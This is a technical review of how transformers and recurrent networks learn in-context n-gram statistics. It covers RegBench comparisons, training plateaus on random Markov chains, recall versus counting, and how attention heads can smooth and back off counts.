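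An automaton emits symbols on its edges, while a hidden Markov model emits them from its states. The researchers therefore gave the hidden Markov model one state for every ordered pair of automaton states, up to 12² = 144. They also blocked transitions that no RegBench automaton can make. For example, a step from state 2 to state 3 can be followed only by a step that leaves state 3. No step can return to the state it left, and every string must begin at the same start state.

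Akyürek and colleagues report that these restrictions significantly improved the baseline's accuracy. The restrictions also build some information about how RegBench works into the baseline, so the paper is not quite right to describe both baselines as using only the information in the prompt.

Some of the n-gram model's errors are permanent, as in the example. The hidden Markov model can represent any RegBench language exactly, but it must estimate well over 3,000 probabilities from a few hundred symbols, and Baum–Welch can converge to a poor solution from a poor starting guess.

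### Most architectures scored below the baselines

The researchers trained ten architectures on next-symbol prediction:

- the transformer, whose attention can reach every earlier position in the prompt
- RetNet and the Linear Transformer, which use a cheaper "linear" form of attention that can run with a fixed-size memory
- four recurrent networks, LSTM, RWKV, GLA and Mamba, which update a fixed-size memory as they read
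- three networks based on convolutions, S4, H3 and Hyena, which apply learned filters along the sequence

Transformers did best on both measures at every training-set size. Most of the others did worse than both the n-gram model and the Baum–Welch baseline, except with very large training sets.

The n-gram model needs no training, so its score is the same whether the networks are trained on 150 prompts or 40,000. A network has to learn from its training prompts that looking for earlier matches helps, and 2,500 prompts give it a little under a million symbols to learn from. The result therefore mainly measures how quickly each architecture learns to use a prompt, and a network that falls below the baseline at 2,500 prompts may pass it at 40,000.

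Poor tuning of the networks is an unlikely explanation. Akyürek and colleagues searched over a grid of sizes, depths and training settings for every architecture, and kept the configuration that did best on validation data. They did not run a comparable search for the n-gram model. Better smoothing would probably have increased the n-gram model's lead over the other networks, and might also have reduced the transformer's lead over the n-gram model.

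No architecture learned the task to any useful degree with a single layer. For transformers, this is what one would expect from the induction-head circuit, since its two heads have to be in different layers. Transformers kept improving with more layers, up to the maximum of 12, while the other networks began to overfit.

The researchers also ran an easier test, associative recall, in which the prompt lists key-value pairs, then repeats one key, and the network has to supply its value. This takes only one successful lookup, whereas in RegBench a network has to combine several matches that may disagree and decide how much context to match. With 5,000 training examples, every architecture except S4 learned associative recall, so a benchmark with only single lookups would have hidden most of the differences between them.

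The transformers' lead is a little surprising because, under standard assumptions, a transformer with limited numerical precision can't recognise certain regular languages, while simple recurrent networks can recognise any regular language. But those results are about exact recognition of strings of any length. RegBench tests approximate prediction over a few hundred symbols, which a network can do well without identifying the automaton.

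### Signs of counting inside the transformer

With enough training data, the transformers beat the n-gram model, so they weren't simply reproducing it. But they might still have been making better use of the same n-gram counts. Akyürek and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the transformers' attention, internal activations and predictions.

They plotted the attention of a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer, trained on 2,500 prompts. The heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous token. Together they give every position information about the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. When the input ended in n h, for instance, it attended to every symbol that had come after n h. This is an n-gram head that matches two tokens, so it has the information needed to compute trigram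 statistics.

The layer-5 head did not favor positions where the automaton had been in the same state. If it behaved this way in the five-state example, then after e a b it would attend equally to what followed a b in the e loop and in the f loop. A network that had inferred the automaton would presumably use only the e loop. However, the plots cover about 30 symbols of one test prompt, and the paper notes that an attention pattern can be consistent with counting without showing that the heads compute counts.

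For more direct evidence, the researchers trained probes, which are small networks that predict a particular quantity from a larger network's activations. Each probe received the activations at one position and a candidate next symbol. It had to predict how often that symbol had followed the current context, what share of the continuations it made up, or whether it had followed at all. The researchers repeated this for contexts of different lengths and reported the best layer of each network.

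All the architectures encoded the overall frequencies of single symbols reasonably well. For bigram and trigram frequencies, probes did much better on transformers than on the other networks, and larger transformers generally encoded trigram frequencies better. Transformers had no clear advantage on raw counts. The difference between frequencies and counts makes sense because a head's attention weights add up to one, so its output is an average over the matching positions. An average shows that c followed a b two-thirds of the time, but not whether that was two times out of three or 20 out of 30.

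Another probe took activations from two positions and predicted whether the automaton had been in the same state at both. This probe also worked better on transformers than on the other networks, which could mean that the transformers keep track of states to some extent. But recent symbols often reveal the state, so the probe would also work fairly well on a network that stores only n-gram statistics. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information to make predictions.

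### How close the predictions are

The last comparison uses only the models' outputs. Akyürek and colleagues measured the total variation distance between different models' predictions over the first 100 symbols of the test prompts, again with 2,500 training prompts.

They added a new model called learned n-gram reweighting. For each possible next symbol, it receives the symbol's overall frequency in the prompt, its frequency after the last token and its frequency after the last two tokens. A small network with one hidden layer turns these numbers into a prediction, without direct access to the prompt. The researchers trained it on the same prompts as the transformers and with the same objective, so it can learn how to smooth the frequencies and how much weight to give each context length. It is in effect an interpolated trigram model that learns its smoothing from other languages. One variant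 receives raw counts, and another receives only whether each continuation has occurred.

| Model | Distance from true language | Distance from 12-layer transformer | Distance from 2-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer transformer | 0.36 | – | 0.19 |
| 8-layer transformer | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 4-layer transformer | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 2-layer transformer | 0.41 | 0.19 | – |
| Trigram model | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
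| Bigram model | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Baum–Welch | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Reweighting, frequencies | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Reweighting, yes or no | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Reweighting, raw counts | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The 12-layer transformer's predictions are closer to the trigram model's (a distance of 0.21) than to Baum–Welch's (0.31) or to the true probabilities (0.36). They are closer still to those of the reweighting network with frequencies (0.16). 12-layer transformers that differ only in their random starting weights are 0.11 apart on average, so 0.16 is small, though the transformer and the reweighting network are not interchangeable.

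Which n-gram model fits best depends on the transformer's depth. The two-layer transformer is closer to the bigram model (0.20) than to the trigram model (0.25), as one would expect from a basic induction circuit. The four-layer transformer is also closer to the bigram model, while the eight-layer one is closer to the trigram model.

The yes-or-no variant does almost as well as the one with frequencies. This is probably because legal symbols are equally likely in RegBench, so beyond showing which symbols are legal, the frequencies add only noise. If the probabilities were uneven, the yes-or-no variant would presumably do much worse.

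All the distances from the truth are large because the first 100 symbols are the hardest part of the prompt. An average RegBench language has about 8 states and 20 edges, and so about 50 possible two-step paths. After 100 symbols, a trigram model has seen each two-symbol context only about twice, which isn't enough to find two or three legal continuations. Over whole prompts, the researchers report a distance of 0.203 for a transformer with the same amount of training data.

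### Similar predictions and the same algorithm

These distances may not show that the transformer is a kind of n-gram model, because all the models are given the same prompt. If a legal symbol doesn't occur early on, every model will give it too little probability, so their predictions will be alike even if their methods differ. But the shared prompt can't fully explain the similarity. The Baum–Welch baseline is given the same prompt and is exactly as far from the truth as the trigram model, yet the transformer is much further from Baum–Welch than from the trigram model. The transformer's errors are more like those of a model that counts short contexts than those of a model that fits an automaton.

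The match with the reweighting network is harder to interpret because some of it may come from shared knowledge. Both models learned from the same prompts and could pick up the same general facts about RegBench languages, such as the equal probabilities of legal symbols. But the reweighting network has no information about contexts longer than two tokens, and it predicts slightly better than the 12-layer transformer (a distance of 0.34 from the truth, against 0.36). The transformer's score on these positions is therefore no evidence that it extracts more from the prompt than the frequencies the network uses.

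The raw-count variant shows that the distances are easy to overinterpret. Counts determine frequencies, so this variant has at least as much information as the one with frequencies, yet it was 0.26 from the transformer and had the worst predictions in the table. Its distance reflects how well a small network learned to use its inputs, and the same must be partly true of the other learned models.

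An average over positions also gives little information about the cases that would settle the question. In the five-state example, a model that tracks states and one that counts trigrams agree about what follows e or f, and disagree only after a b. A sharper test would score only the positions where the trigram context leaves the state ambiguous but earlier symbols determine it. A transformer that spread its probability over a, c and d there would be behaving like a trigram model, while one that left out the illegal symbol would be using more than trigram counts.

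Another limitation is that all the distances come from transformers trained on 2,500 prompts. The transformers' advantage over the n-gram model depends on having enough training data, so a transformer trained on 40,000 prompts may rely on something beyond trigram frequencies. The researchers repeated the probes at 40,000 prompts and got similar results, but probes show only what information is present, not whether the transformer uses it.

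Akyürek and colleagues write that attention plots, probes and comparisons of outputs all have known limitations, and they base their argument on the agreement between the three. They say the transformer "may implement an implicit smoothing mechanism" like the one in the reweighting network, and that its success comes in part from n-gram statistics. They go further in their conclusion, writing that transformers "succeed by implementing in-context n-gram heads". The evidence supports the more cautious wording. It would be stronger if they had disabled the layer-5 head and shown that predictions got worse.

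### Adding n-gram heads to other networks

The researchers did run an experiment in the opposite direction. If transformers do well because they can compute n-gram statistics, other architectures should improve when given the same ability. They built a fixed n-gram head and inserted it into RetNet and GLA, two of the networks that had done worse than transformers.

The inserted head doesn't learn where to attend. At position i it finds every earlier place where the same m tokens occurred, takes the activations at the positions just after those places, and averages them with equal weight. It then combines the result with the current activation:

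new hᵢ = W₁hᵢ + W₂ · (average of hⱼ over positions j that followed a match)

Only the matrices W₁ and W₂ are learned. If the head finds no match, the average is zero. A single head does not back off, but the researchers inserted heads with m = 1, 2 and 3 one after another, which supply bigram, trigram and 4-gram statistics. The rest of the network can therefore learn to rely on a shorter match when a longer one is missing. The results below are for 2,500 training prompts.

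| Network | Total variation distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 0.392 | 0.800 |
| RetNet with m = 1 | 0.310 | 0.814 |
| RetNet with m = 1, 2 | 0.229 | 0.925 |
| RetNet with m = 1, 2, 3 | 0.217 | 0.940 |
| GLA | 0.624 | 0.526 |
| GLA with m = 1 | 0.302 | 0.819 |
| GLA with m = 1, 2 | 0.211 | 0.929 |
| GLA with m = 1, 2, 3 | 0.207 | 0.946 |
| Transformer | 0.203 | 0.926 |

With all three heads, both networks nearly match the transformer's distance and exceed its accuracy. The one-token head alone halves GLA's distance, so GLA apparently hadn't learned even a basic induction head from 2,500 prompts. It helps RetNet less. Adding the two-token head raises the accuracy of both networks from about 0.82 to about 0.93, and the three-token head adds little more. The useful context in these languages therefore seems to be mostly one or two symbols long, at least for prompts of this length.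 This fits the transformer's resemblance to a trigram model.

This is the paper's best evidence that n-gram statistics matter for RegBench, because the researchers changed the networks and measured the effect. It shows that the statistics are enough to bring two weaker networks up to the transformer's level, but it doesn't prove that the transformer gets there the same way. The heads also give RetNet and GLA direct access to any earlier position, which their fixed-size memories don't provide, and some of the improvement might come from that access. The experiment didn't test ordinary attention layers in place of the heads, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. The same heads also improved models of ordinary text, so they are useful beyond random automata.

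### Later architectures

The 2024 ranking held up at first. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) also found that Mamba did worse than a transformer on RegBench, and described hybrids of the two as promising. But it cites earlier results on GINC, another artificial test of in-context learning, where LSTMs did better than transformers. The transformer's advantage on RegBench and similar tasks therefore doesn't extend to every artificial language.

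Newer recurrent designs then narrowed the gap with transformers. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) reports that DeltaNet "performs strongly compared to baselines" on RegBench, where the baselines are other neural networks. The network in *MesaNet* (2025) matched transformers on RegBench and beat the other recurrent networks, so the 2024 finding that transformers beat every alternative no longer holds for the best recurrent designs.

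The way these networks store information suggests a reason. Linear attention keeps a memory matrix S. For each token, it adds the product of a value vector v and a key vector k to S, and it later retrieves information by multiplying S by a query. In an ideal case, the key represents the preceding context h, the value represents the token w that followed, and different contexts have keys of length one at right angles to each other. Plain linear attention then retrieves the sum of the values for all the tokens that followed h, which amounts to the raw counts c(hw).

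DeltaNet replaces part of what was stored under a key each time the key recurs. Its update is

S ← S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and β is between 0 and 1. Multiplying both sides by k shows what happens to the entry for that context:

Sk ← (1 − β)Sk + βv

This is a running average of the tokens that have followed h, with more weight on recent ones. DeltaNet can therefore retrieve something close to frequencies, whereas plain linear attention retrieves counts.

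MesaNet goes a step further. At each token, its main layer finds the matrix that best predicts all the values so far from their keys, with a penalty that keeps the matrix small. In the same ideal case, with no forgetting of older tokens and a penalty of strength λ, the entry for token w after context h is

c(hw) / (c(h) + λ)

These are the in-context n-gram frequencies with probability λ / (c(h) + λ) held back. The amount held back shrinks as the context recurs, much like the probability reserved in a back-off model. A trained MesaNet may not organise its keys this neatly, so this describes what the layer could compute, not what it has been shown to do.

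This works only if the keys represent several recent tokens. In DeltaNet and MesaNet, a short convolution mixes each key with those of the three tokens before it, which makes multi-token contexts easy to represent. The convolution can't be enough by itself, because Mamba also has one and still did worse than transformers.

RegBench is still a common test for new forms of attention. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) uses it in a study of attention rules that also covers Memory Mosaics, which are networks built from associative memories. *ZeroS* (2026) and *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) use it to test new types of linear attention, and *Switching Linear Attention* also tracks accuracy as the training set grows.

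Scores from different papers are hard to compare directly. MesaNet's hyperparameter search closely follows the original but trains for 50 passes through the data, where Akyürek and colleagues used 200 or 400. The tests of DeltaNet, MesaNet, ZeroS and Switching Linear Attention also report accuracy, which counts any legal symbol as fully correct. In 2024, RetNet and GLA with n-gram heads beat the transformer on accuracy but did slightly worse on total variation distance, so a network that matches transformers on accuracy may still estimate probabilities less accurately.

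Kapl and colleagues compared transformers by total variation distance. All their models apply 12 layers to each token, but one, a looped model, repeats two distinct layers, and another gains its layers gradually during training. Both predicted better than an ordinary transformer within the first string of a new language, from about the 15th symbol on. This early in a prompt, few two-symbol contexts have occurred before, so a trigram model would have to back off most of the time. Differences at this stage may depend more on what a network has learned about RegBench languages in general, or on how well it uses one-symbol matches, than on how well it counts longer contexts.

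## Markov chains: comparing training stages with unigram, bigram and trigram predictors

In RegBench, the counter serves only as a comparison for the neural networks, because nobody can compute the best possible predictor for the benchmark's random automata. Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on a simpler source, for which counting gives the best predictions available. A program generates each training sequence from a new Markov chain, usually with two or three symbols. Storing individual chains in the weights would be useless, so the network has to estimate the chain's probabilities from the prefix.

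### Why add-α counting is optimal here

A chain has one set of next-symbol probabilities for each symbol, called a row. The program draws each row independently from a Dirichlet distribution. For a row p₁, …, p_k, its density is proportional to

p₁^(α−1) · p₂^(α−1) · … · p_k^(α−1)

With α = 1, the value in most of these experiments, all rows are equally likely. A smaller α favours rows in which a few symbols have most of the probability.

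Suppose the prefix ends in symbol i, and j has followed i c_j times so far. Given the row for i, the probability of those transitions is the product of all the p_j^(c_j). By Bayes' rule, the density of the row given the prefix is proportional to this product times the original density:

p₁^(c₁+α−1) · p₂^(c₂+α−1) · … · p_k^(c_k+α−1)

This is another Dirichlet distribution, with the counts added to α. Transitions out of other symbols depend on other rows, which are independent of this one, so they don't affect this distribution.

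The predictor still has to choose a single set of probabilities q. Its expected log loss is −Σ E[p_j] log q_j, which is lowest when each q_j equals the average of p_j. In a Dirichlet distribution, that average is the symbol's parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters:

q_j = (c_j + α) / (N + kα)

Here N is the sum of the counts. This is add-α smoothing with α taken from the source instead of tuned. It is optimal if the first symbol of the sequence carries no information about the chain, and very nearly optimal otherwise.

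The prefix b a b b a a b a ends in a, which has been followed by b twice and by a once. With α = 1, all values of p, the probability of b after a, are equally likely before any text is seen. Given the prefix, the density of p is 12p²(1−p), and its average is 12 × (1/4 − 1/5) = 3/5. Add-one smoothing gives the same answer, (2 + 1) / (3 + 2), while the raw counts give 2/3. The four transitions out of b don't affect this prediction. If the source had α = 1/2, the best prediction would be 2.5/4, or 0.625, because transition rows that strongly favor one symbol would be more common.

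Averaged over many new chains, no predictor can have a lower log loss than this counter. If a network did clearly better, the test would most likely contain a mistake. The proof assumes that the counter uses contexts of the right length, and the best predictor is more complicated when the order of the chain is unknown.

### Plateaus and sudden drops

Edelman and colleagues trained a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers (which process each position separately). During training, they measured the KL divergence between its predictions and those of three simple predictors: a uniform guess, a unigram predictor and a bigram predictor. The unigram and bigram predictors use counts from the prefix.

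A unigram predictor can miss nearly all of a Markov chain's structure. If a two-symbol chain switches symbol with probability 0.9 at every step, each symbol makes up half the sequence. A unigram predictor then does no better than chance, with a log loss of 0.69 nats, while a bigram predictor's loss approaches 0.33 nats.

The network's loss fell quickly at first, plateaued for a long time, then dropped suddenly to near the optimum. On the plateau, its loss was about the same as the unigram predictor's. Predictors with equal losses can still make different predictions, but the network was also much closer in KL divergence to the unigram predictor than to the bigram one during the plateau. At the second drop, it moved towards the bigram predictor and away from the unigram one.

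The attention patterns also changed, and by the end of training the two layers formed an induction circuit. A one-layer transformer never showed the second drop.

The researchers also trained networks on order-2 chains, using sequences of 200 tokens. A network with three attention heads per layer went through four stages, matching first a uniform guess and then the unigram, bigram and trigram predictors. Networks with one head per layer never did better than the bigram predictor. In this experiment, comparing the network with all the n-gram predictors is more useful than comparing it with the optimal one alone, because it shows what the network has learned at each plateau.

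The unigram stage seems to delay the bigram solution. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains whose overall symbol frequencies don't help predict the next symbol, the networks learned bigram counting much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. This evidence is not conclusive, because changing the training chains may have altered more than the unigram signal.

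### Why training stalls

The plateau probably occurs because each layer is useful only once the other is partly learned. Edelman and colleagues analysed a reduced model that learns a set of weights for how far back the first layer looks and a matrix for which symbols the second layer treats as a match. With two-symbol chains and a uniform start, the first gradient step already favours matching identical symbols, since the diagonal of the matrix grows about four times as much as the rest. But in the first layer, the same step mostly favours the current token and does not single out the previous one. The weight on the previous token becomes the largest only after the second step, once the matrix has begun to favour identical symbols.

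The analysis also predicts a side effect: extra weight on the tokens three, five and so on places back, though only the previous token helps. Real transformers showed this pattern shortly before the second drop, which suggests that the reduced model has something in common with them.

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion give a more general explanation in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*. They study sources that require an n-gram predictor. A sub-n-gram predictor uses a shorter context than the source requires, and they prove that the weights at which a transformer computes one are near-stationary points of the loss, where the gradient is almost zero. Training follows the gradient, so it slows almost to a stop there.

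When a network has learned bigram counting on an order-2 chain, its prediction after b is a blend of what follows the pair "a b" and what follows the pair "b b". The blend is usually wrong in both cases, but the errors cancel on average over all the occasions when the last token is b. To separate the two cases, a head in the first layer has to copy the older token, and the second layer has to compare it with the current context. Neither change helps without the other, so if u and v are their strengths, the benefit depends on the product uv, and its derivative with respect to each is zero at u = v = 0.

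The theorem gives the size of the gradient at such a point as at most, up to constant factors,

√c · E‖p − p̂ₖ‖² + T√c · e^(−c)

T is the length of the sequence and c is the scale of the attention weights. p̂ₖ is the k-gram prediction from raw counts, and p is the true distribution given the same k−1 tokens. The first term comes from noise in the counts. The second comes from attention to positions that don't match, which decreases as c grows. Both terms go to zero if T and c grow together. In the paper, the first term falls exponentially with T. The mean squared error of an observed frequency normally falls only as 1/T, but the conclusion still holds because the first term shrinks as 1/√T when c is proportional to T.

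The proof is for a simplified two-layer transformer with orthogonal token vectors and no feed-forward layers. The first layer attends by position only, and the second has a single head that copies tokens unchanged. The loss is averaged over the whole source, not over a batch of training sequences. Varre and colleagues say the construction extends to more ordinary transformers.

The assumption of infinite length is harder to remove, and they write that it is unclear which estimator transformers learn from finite sequences. Their own experiment uses five symbols and sequences of only 32 tokens, so any given pair of symbols occurs about once per sequence, but the plateaus still appeared. On the bigram plateau, both heads in the first layer attended to the previous token. Then one of them shifted to the token before that, and the loss fell again.

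The theorem also leaves open whether training reaches these points, and in what order. A version of the argument covers predictors that match only the token two places back, so the theorem can't explain why the network learned to use the previous token first. It also doesn't explain how training leaves a plateau. Varre and colleagues suggest that random noise or the curvature of the loss may be responsible, but don't analyse either.

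### How training leaves the unigram plateau

Gibson and colleagues explain the step from unigram to bigram counting using a reduced transformer in which two parameters control most of the change. The parameter δ sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, and β sets how strongly the second layer attends to matches. In infinitely long sequences, only the product βδ lowers the loss, so the gradient at β = δ = 0 is zero. In a sequence of finite length N, each parameter also has a small separate effect on the loss.

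Part of this effect comes from a slight tendency of chains to return to the symbol they were at two steps earlier. In a random ten-symbol chain, the probability of this averages 10.8%, compared with 10% by chance. The token before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next token than a typical token is. This pushes δ upwards with a strength proportional to 1/N, and another weak correlation pushes β upwards in proportion to (log N)/N. Both changes happen to move the model towards the bigram solution. Training drifts slowly until the attention begins to sharpen, and then the loss drops suddenly.

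The researchers tested this by resampling the second-to-last symbol of each sequence, which removes the push on δ. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time rather than linearly. The theory also predicts that plateaus last longer with longer sequences, roughly as N/log N when the network trains only on the final prediction of each sequence. Their simulations matched this, at least with simple gradient descent. The theory leaves out the effects of more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings.

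### Training on a limited set of chains

If the same chains keep coming back in training, a network can recall a stored chain instead of counting. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sets of 4 to 2,048 ten-symbol chains, then tested them on those chains and on new ones. They describe the networks' behaviour with four predictors:

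| Predictor | What it uses from the prefix | What it predicts from |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram counting | Symbol frequencies | The same frequencies |
| Bigram counting | Transition counts | Add-one smoothing of the counts after the current symbol |
| Unigram recall | Symbol frequencies | Stored chains, weighted by how well each explains the frequencies |
| Bigram recall | Transitions | Stored chains, weighted by how well each explains the transitions |

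Suppose the training set contains only two chains, equally common, with symbols a and b. The first switches symbol with probability 0.9 at each step, and the second with probability 0.2. After the prefix a b a b a, bigram recall gives the first chain a weight of 0.9⁴ / (0.9⁴ + 0.2⁴), or 0.998, and gives b a probability of 0.898. Add-one counting gives b only 0.75, because the prefix contains just two transitions out of a, both to b. If the first chain produced the prefix, the true probability of b is 0.9, which recall nearly matches after five tokens.

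Now suppose the prefix comes from a new chain that switches half the time. With an empty prefix, recall averages the two stored chains and gives a switch a probability of 0.55, which is nearly right. As the prefix grows, the second chain fits it better than the first, and the prediction moves to 0.2. Counting converges to the correct 0.5. Park and colleagues describe the same problem with ten-symbol chains, where recall gets worse on new chains as the prefix gets longer. This happens because the closest stored chain is usually further from the new one than the average of all the stored chains is.

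After 839 training steps, networks trained on small sets of chains predicted new chains badly. The error on new chains dropped abruptly at training sets of about 64 chains, and with larger sets it was almost as low as on the training chains.

Further training could make predictions on new chains worse. With 128 training chains, the error on new chains fell sharply after about 600 steps, when bigram counting appeared, then rose again while the error on the training chains kept falling. Training minimizes error only on the training chains, and recall predicts those better than counting does, so recall gradually replaced counting.

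The number of chains needed for counting depends on the network and the source. With an embedding four times as wide and the same estimated compute, counting appeared only with 1,024 or more chains. With two-symbol chains, which are easier to store, even 2,048 were not enough.

Gibson and colleagues found the same four kinds of behaviour and estimated two thresholds for their own networks. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks went from unigram counting to recall without learning bigram counting. With between 94 and about 7,000 chains, they learned bigram counting first and later switched to recall. With more than about 7,000, they should keep using bigram counting indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated the upper threshold from how much longer the switch took as the number of chains grew, and a second method puts it at about 5,000.

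The lower threshold seems to depend on which circuit forms first. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains from different random starts, some learned to count bigrams early and others never did. Slowing down only the counting circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Giving part of the network the current chain's identity, which speeds up recall, raised it tenfold. Nguyen and Reddy (2025), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had already found on another artificial task that the circuits for memorising and generalising develop largely independently, as a race between them requires.

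The upper threshold depends more on capacity. In a reduced model of the recall circuit, the main limit was the part that turns an identified chain into next-symbol probabilities. Removing one hidden layer from that part cut the threshold to about a tenth of its original value.

### Telling recall from counting

The add-one bigram counter is most useful here as a baseline for networks on the training chains. No method without information about those particular chains can be expected to beat it, so a network with a clearly lower loss must have stored something about them. Gibson and colleagues use this lower loss as their sign that a network has switched to recall.

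The test works best with short prefixes. With ten symbols and a prefix of 100 tokens, the current symbol has occurred about ten times, and the counter's expected log loss is still about 0.20 above the minimum. After 10,000 tokens the gap is under 0.005, so recall can barely improve on the counter. For a set of 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues found that ideal bigram recall was close to its best after about 100 tokens, while the counter took about 10,000 to become comparable.

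New chains provide a second check, since only a network that recalls its training chains should do much worse on new ones. Park and colleagues added a more direct test. They gave a network a prefix from a new chain, inferred transition probabilities from its predictions, and measured how far these were from the nearest training chain and from the nearest chain in an equally large, freshly drawn set. A network that only counts should be about equally close to both sets, while one that recalls should be closer to the training set.

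Neither check shows whether the network uses symbol frequencies or transitions, so Park and colleagues shuffled the prefix, which keeps the frequencies but destroys the order. Shuffling should make the predictions much worse if the network uses transitions, but should hardly change them if it uses only unigram frequencies.

Many networks are between these types. Park and colleagues used only training chains to fit each network's predictions as a weighted mixture of the four predictors, and the fit was almost perfect. The same weights also predicted how the error on new chains would fall and rise during training. This is better evidence than the fit alone, since a mixture of four predictors might match a network's predictions on training chains without describing how it behaves on new ones.

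Comparing a network with the bigram counter can't distinguish recall from counting when both make the same predictions. On training chains with very long prefixes, for example, both converge on the true probabilities. Comparing only losses can also mislead, because the loss of unigram recall rises as the set of chains grows and eventually passes that of bigram counting. Near the crossover, a network could have the same loss as the counter while doing something quite different, so researchers need to compare the predictions themselves.

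A network can match the bigram counter's predictions without looking up earlier occurrences of the current token, so identifying its circuit requires examining its internals. The bigram recall circuit in Gibson and colleagues' networks has no induction head. It turns each pair of neighbouring tokens into a vector, averages the vectors over the whole prefix, and uses the average to identify the chain. When the researchers replaced this average with one from another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to the other chain. But a reduced model with only this kind of circuit also came close to the bigram counter on new chains, provided that it trained on enough chains and its average was a vector of at least about 100 numbers, one for each possible transition.

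Comparing training chains with new ones also requires knowing which chains the network trained on. Park and colleagues knew this, and could reconstruct stored transition probabilities from individual neurons in networks that relied on recall. No one can list the sources that a language model trained on web text may have stored.

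## Smoothing and back-off inside attention heads

Transformers trained on random Markov chains come close to add-α counting, which is optimal for such chains. An idealised induction head computes only raw frequencies, so a network that approaches the optimum must also smooth them. D'Angelo and colleagues show that the attention head can do the smoothing itself if its attention is not perfectly sharp.

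### Proofs that transformers can compute n-gram models

In *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, Svete and Cotterell (2024) prove that a transformer can reproduce any n-gram model exactly. In one construction, each of the n−1 heads in a single layer copies a different one of the last n−1 tokens, and the network looks up the next-token probabilities for those tokens in a stored matrix. The proof requires attention that can give positions a weight of exactly zero, which the usual softmax never does.

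This is a corpus n-gram model, since its probabilities are stored in the weights and don't change with the prompt. The lookup uses a vector with one entry for every possible context, which is 2.5 billion entries for a trigram model with a 50,000-token vocabulary. Svete and Cotterell also give a construction with n−1 layers of one head each, so we can't tell from a single head's attention pattern whether a network computes an n-gram model.

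*What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote, Makkuva et al., 2025) proves a similar result for counts from the prompt. Two layers with one head each can compute (k+1)-gram frequencies for any k, whereas earlier constructions needed k heads or a third layer. The first head averages the k previous tokens with weights proportional to 3, 9, 27 and so on, giving the oldest token the largest weight, so that a single average encodes which token was in each position. With k = 2, the average is 3/4 a + 1/4 b for the context "a b" and 3/4 b + 1/4 a for "b a".

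Each position now has a description of the tokens before it, but the last position also needs one that includes its own token. The feed-forward layer computes this by removing the oldest token and adding the current one. The oldest token is easy to find because it always has more than two-thirds of the weight. The second head compares the two kinds of description by cosine similarity, which is 1 only if all k tokens match. Multiplying the similarity by a very large constant concentrates attention on the full matches.

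Such a proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. When Ekbote and colleagues trained a two-layer network on order-3 chains, its first head gave increasing weight to older tokens, as in the construction. But their proof about gradient descent covers only order-1 chains and a reduced model.

### How a head scores partial matches

D'Angelo and colleagues use a "disentangled" transformer. It has no feed-forward layers, and it stores each layer's output next to the input instead of adding the two, which makes the weights easier to interpret. Their construction for order-k chains has two layers.

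The first layer has k heads. Head r attends to the token r places back and copies it, so every position ends up with its own token and the k tokens before it.

The second layer has one head, which compares the last k tokens of the prompt with the k tokens before each earlier position. If the most recent token is the same in both, the position's attention score rises by β₁. If the next most recent token is the same, the score rises by β₂, and so on. The softmax exponentiates these scores, so each match multiplies the position's weight by e^β. A position with no matches has a weight of 1.

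The head then takes a weighted average of the tokens at all these positions, which the network outputs as its prediction. If the prompt starts with a beginning-of-sequence token, the head gives that token a fixed weight of e^κ. The token's embedding is an equal mixture of all the symbols, so this weight is split equally among them.

The resulting prediction for symbol m is equation 8 in the paper:

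P(m) = [e^κ/|V| + Σ e^(β_M) · N_M(m)] / [e^κ + Σ e^(β_M) · N_M]

Both sums run over every pattern of matches M, such as "only the most recent token". N_M is the number of earlier positions with exactly that pattern, and N_M(m) is how many of those contain m. β_M is the sum of the β values for the matching places. The probability of m is its share of the total weight, including an equal share of the beginning-of-sequence token's weight. Without that token, the two e^κ terms disappear.

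An n-gram model that backs off drops the oldest token first, so its shorter matches always include the most recent token. Equation 8 also counts positions that match only an older token.

### The example prefix again

This calculation uses the prefix a b c a b d a b c c b a a b from the back-off example, with k = 2, no beginning token and a weight of 3 per matching token (β = ln 3 ≈ 1.10). The prefix ends in a b. The first two positions are excluded because they don't have two tokens before them, which leaves twelve positions.

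| Position | Two tokens before | Token there | What matches a b | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a b | c | both | 9 |
| 4 | b c | a | neither | 1 |
| 5 | c a | b | neither | 1 |
| 6 | a b | d | both | 9 |
| 7 | b d | a | neither | 1 |
| 8 | d a | b | neither | 1 |
| 9 | a b | c | both | 9 |
| 10 | b c | c | neither | 1 |
| 11 | c c | b | neither | 1 |
| 12 | c b | a | recent token | 3 |
| 13 | b a | a | neither | 1 |
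| 14 | a a | b | older token | 3 |

The weights add up to 40. Symbol c has a total weight of 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, d has 9, and a and b have 6 each. The predicted probabilities are therefore 19/40 for c, 9/40 for d, and 6/40 each for a and b.

The table below compares this prediction with others for the same prefix. The last two rows include a beginning token with the weight of four full matches, one for each symbol.

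| Predictor | a | b | c | d | Log loss if b | Log loss if c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-off, discount 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Head, weight 3 per match | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.475 | 0.225 | 1.90 | 0.74 |
| Head, very large weight | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | infinite | 0.41 |
| Head, weight 3, beginning token | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.368 | 0.237 | 1.62 | 1.00 |
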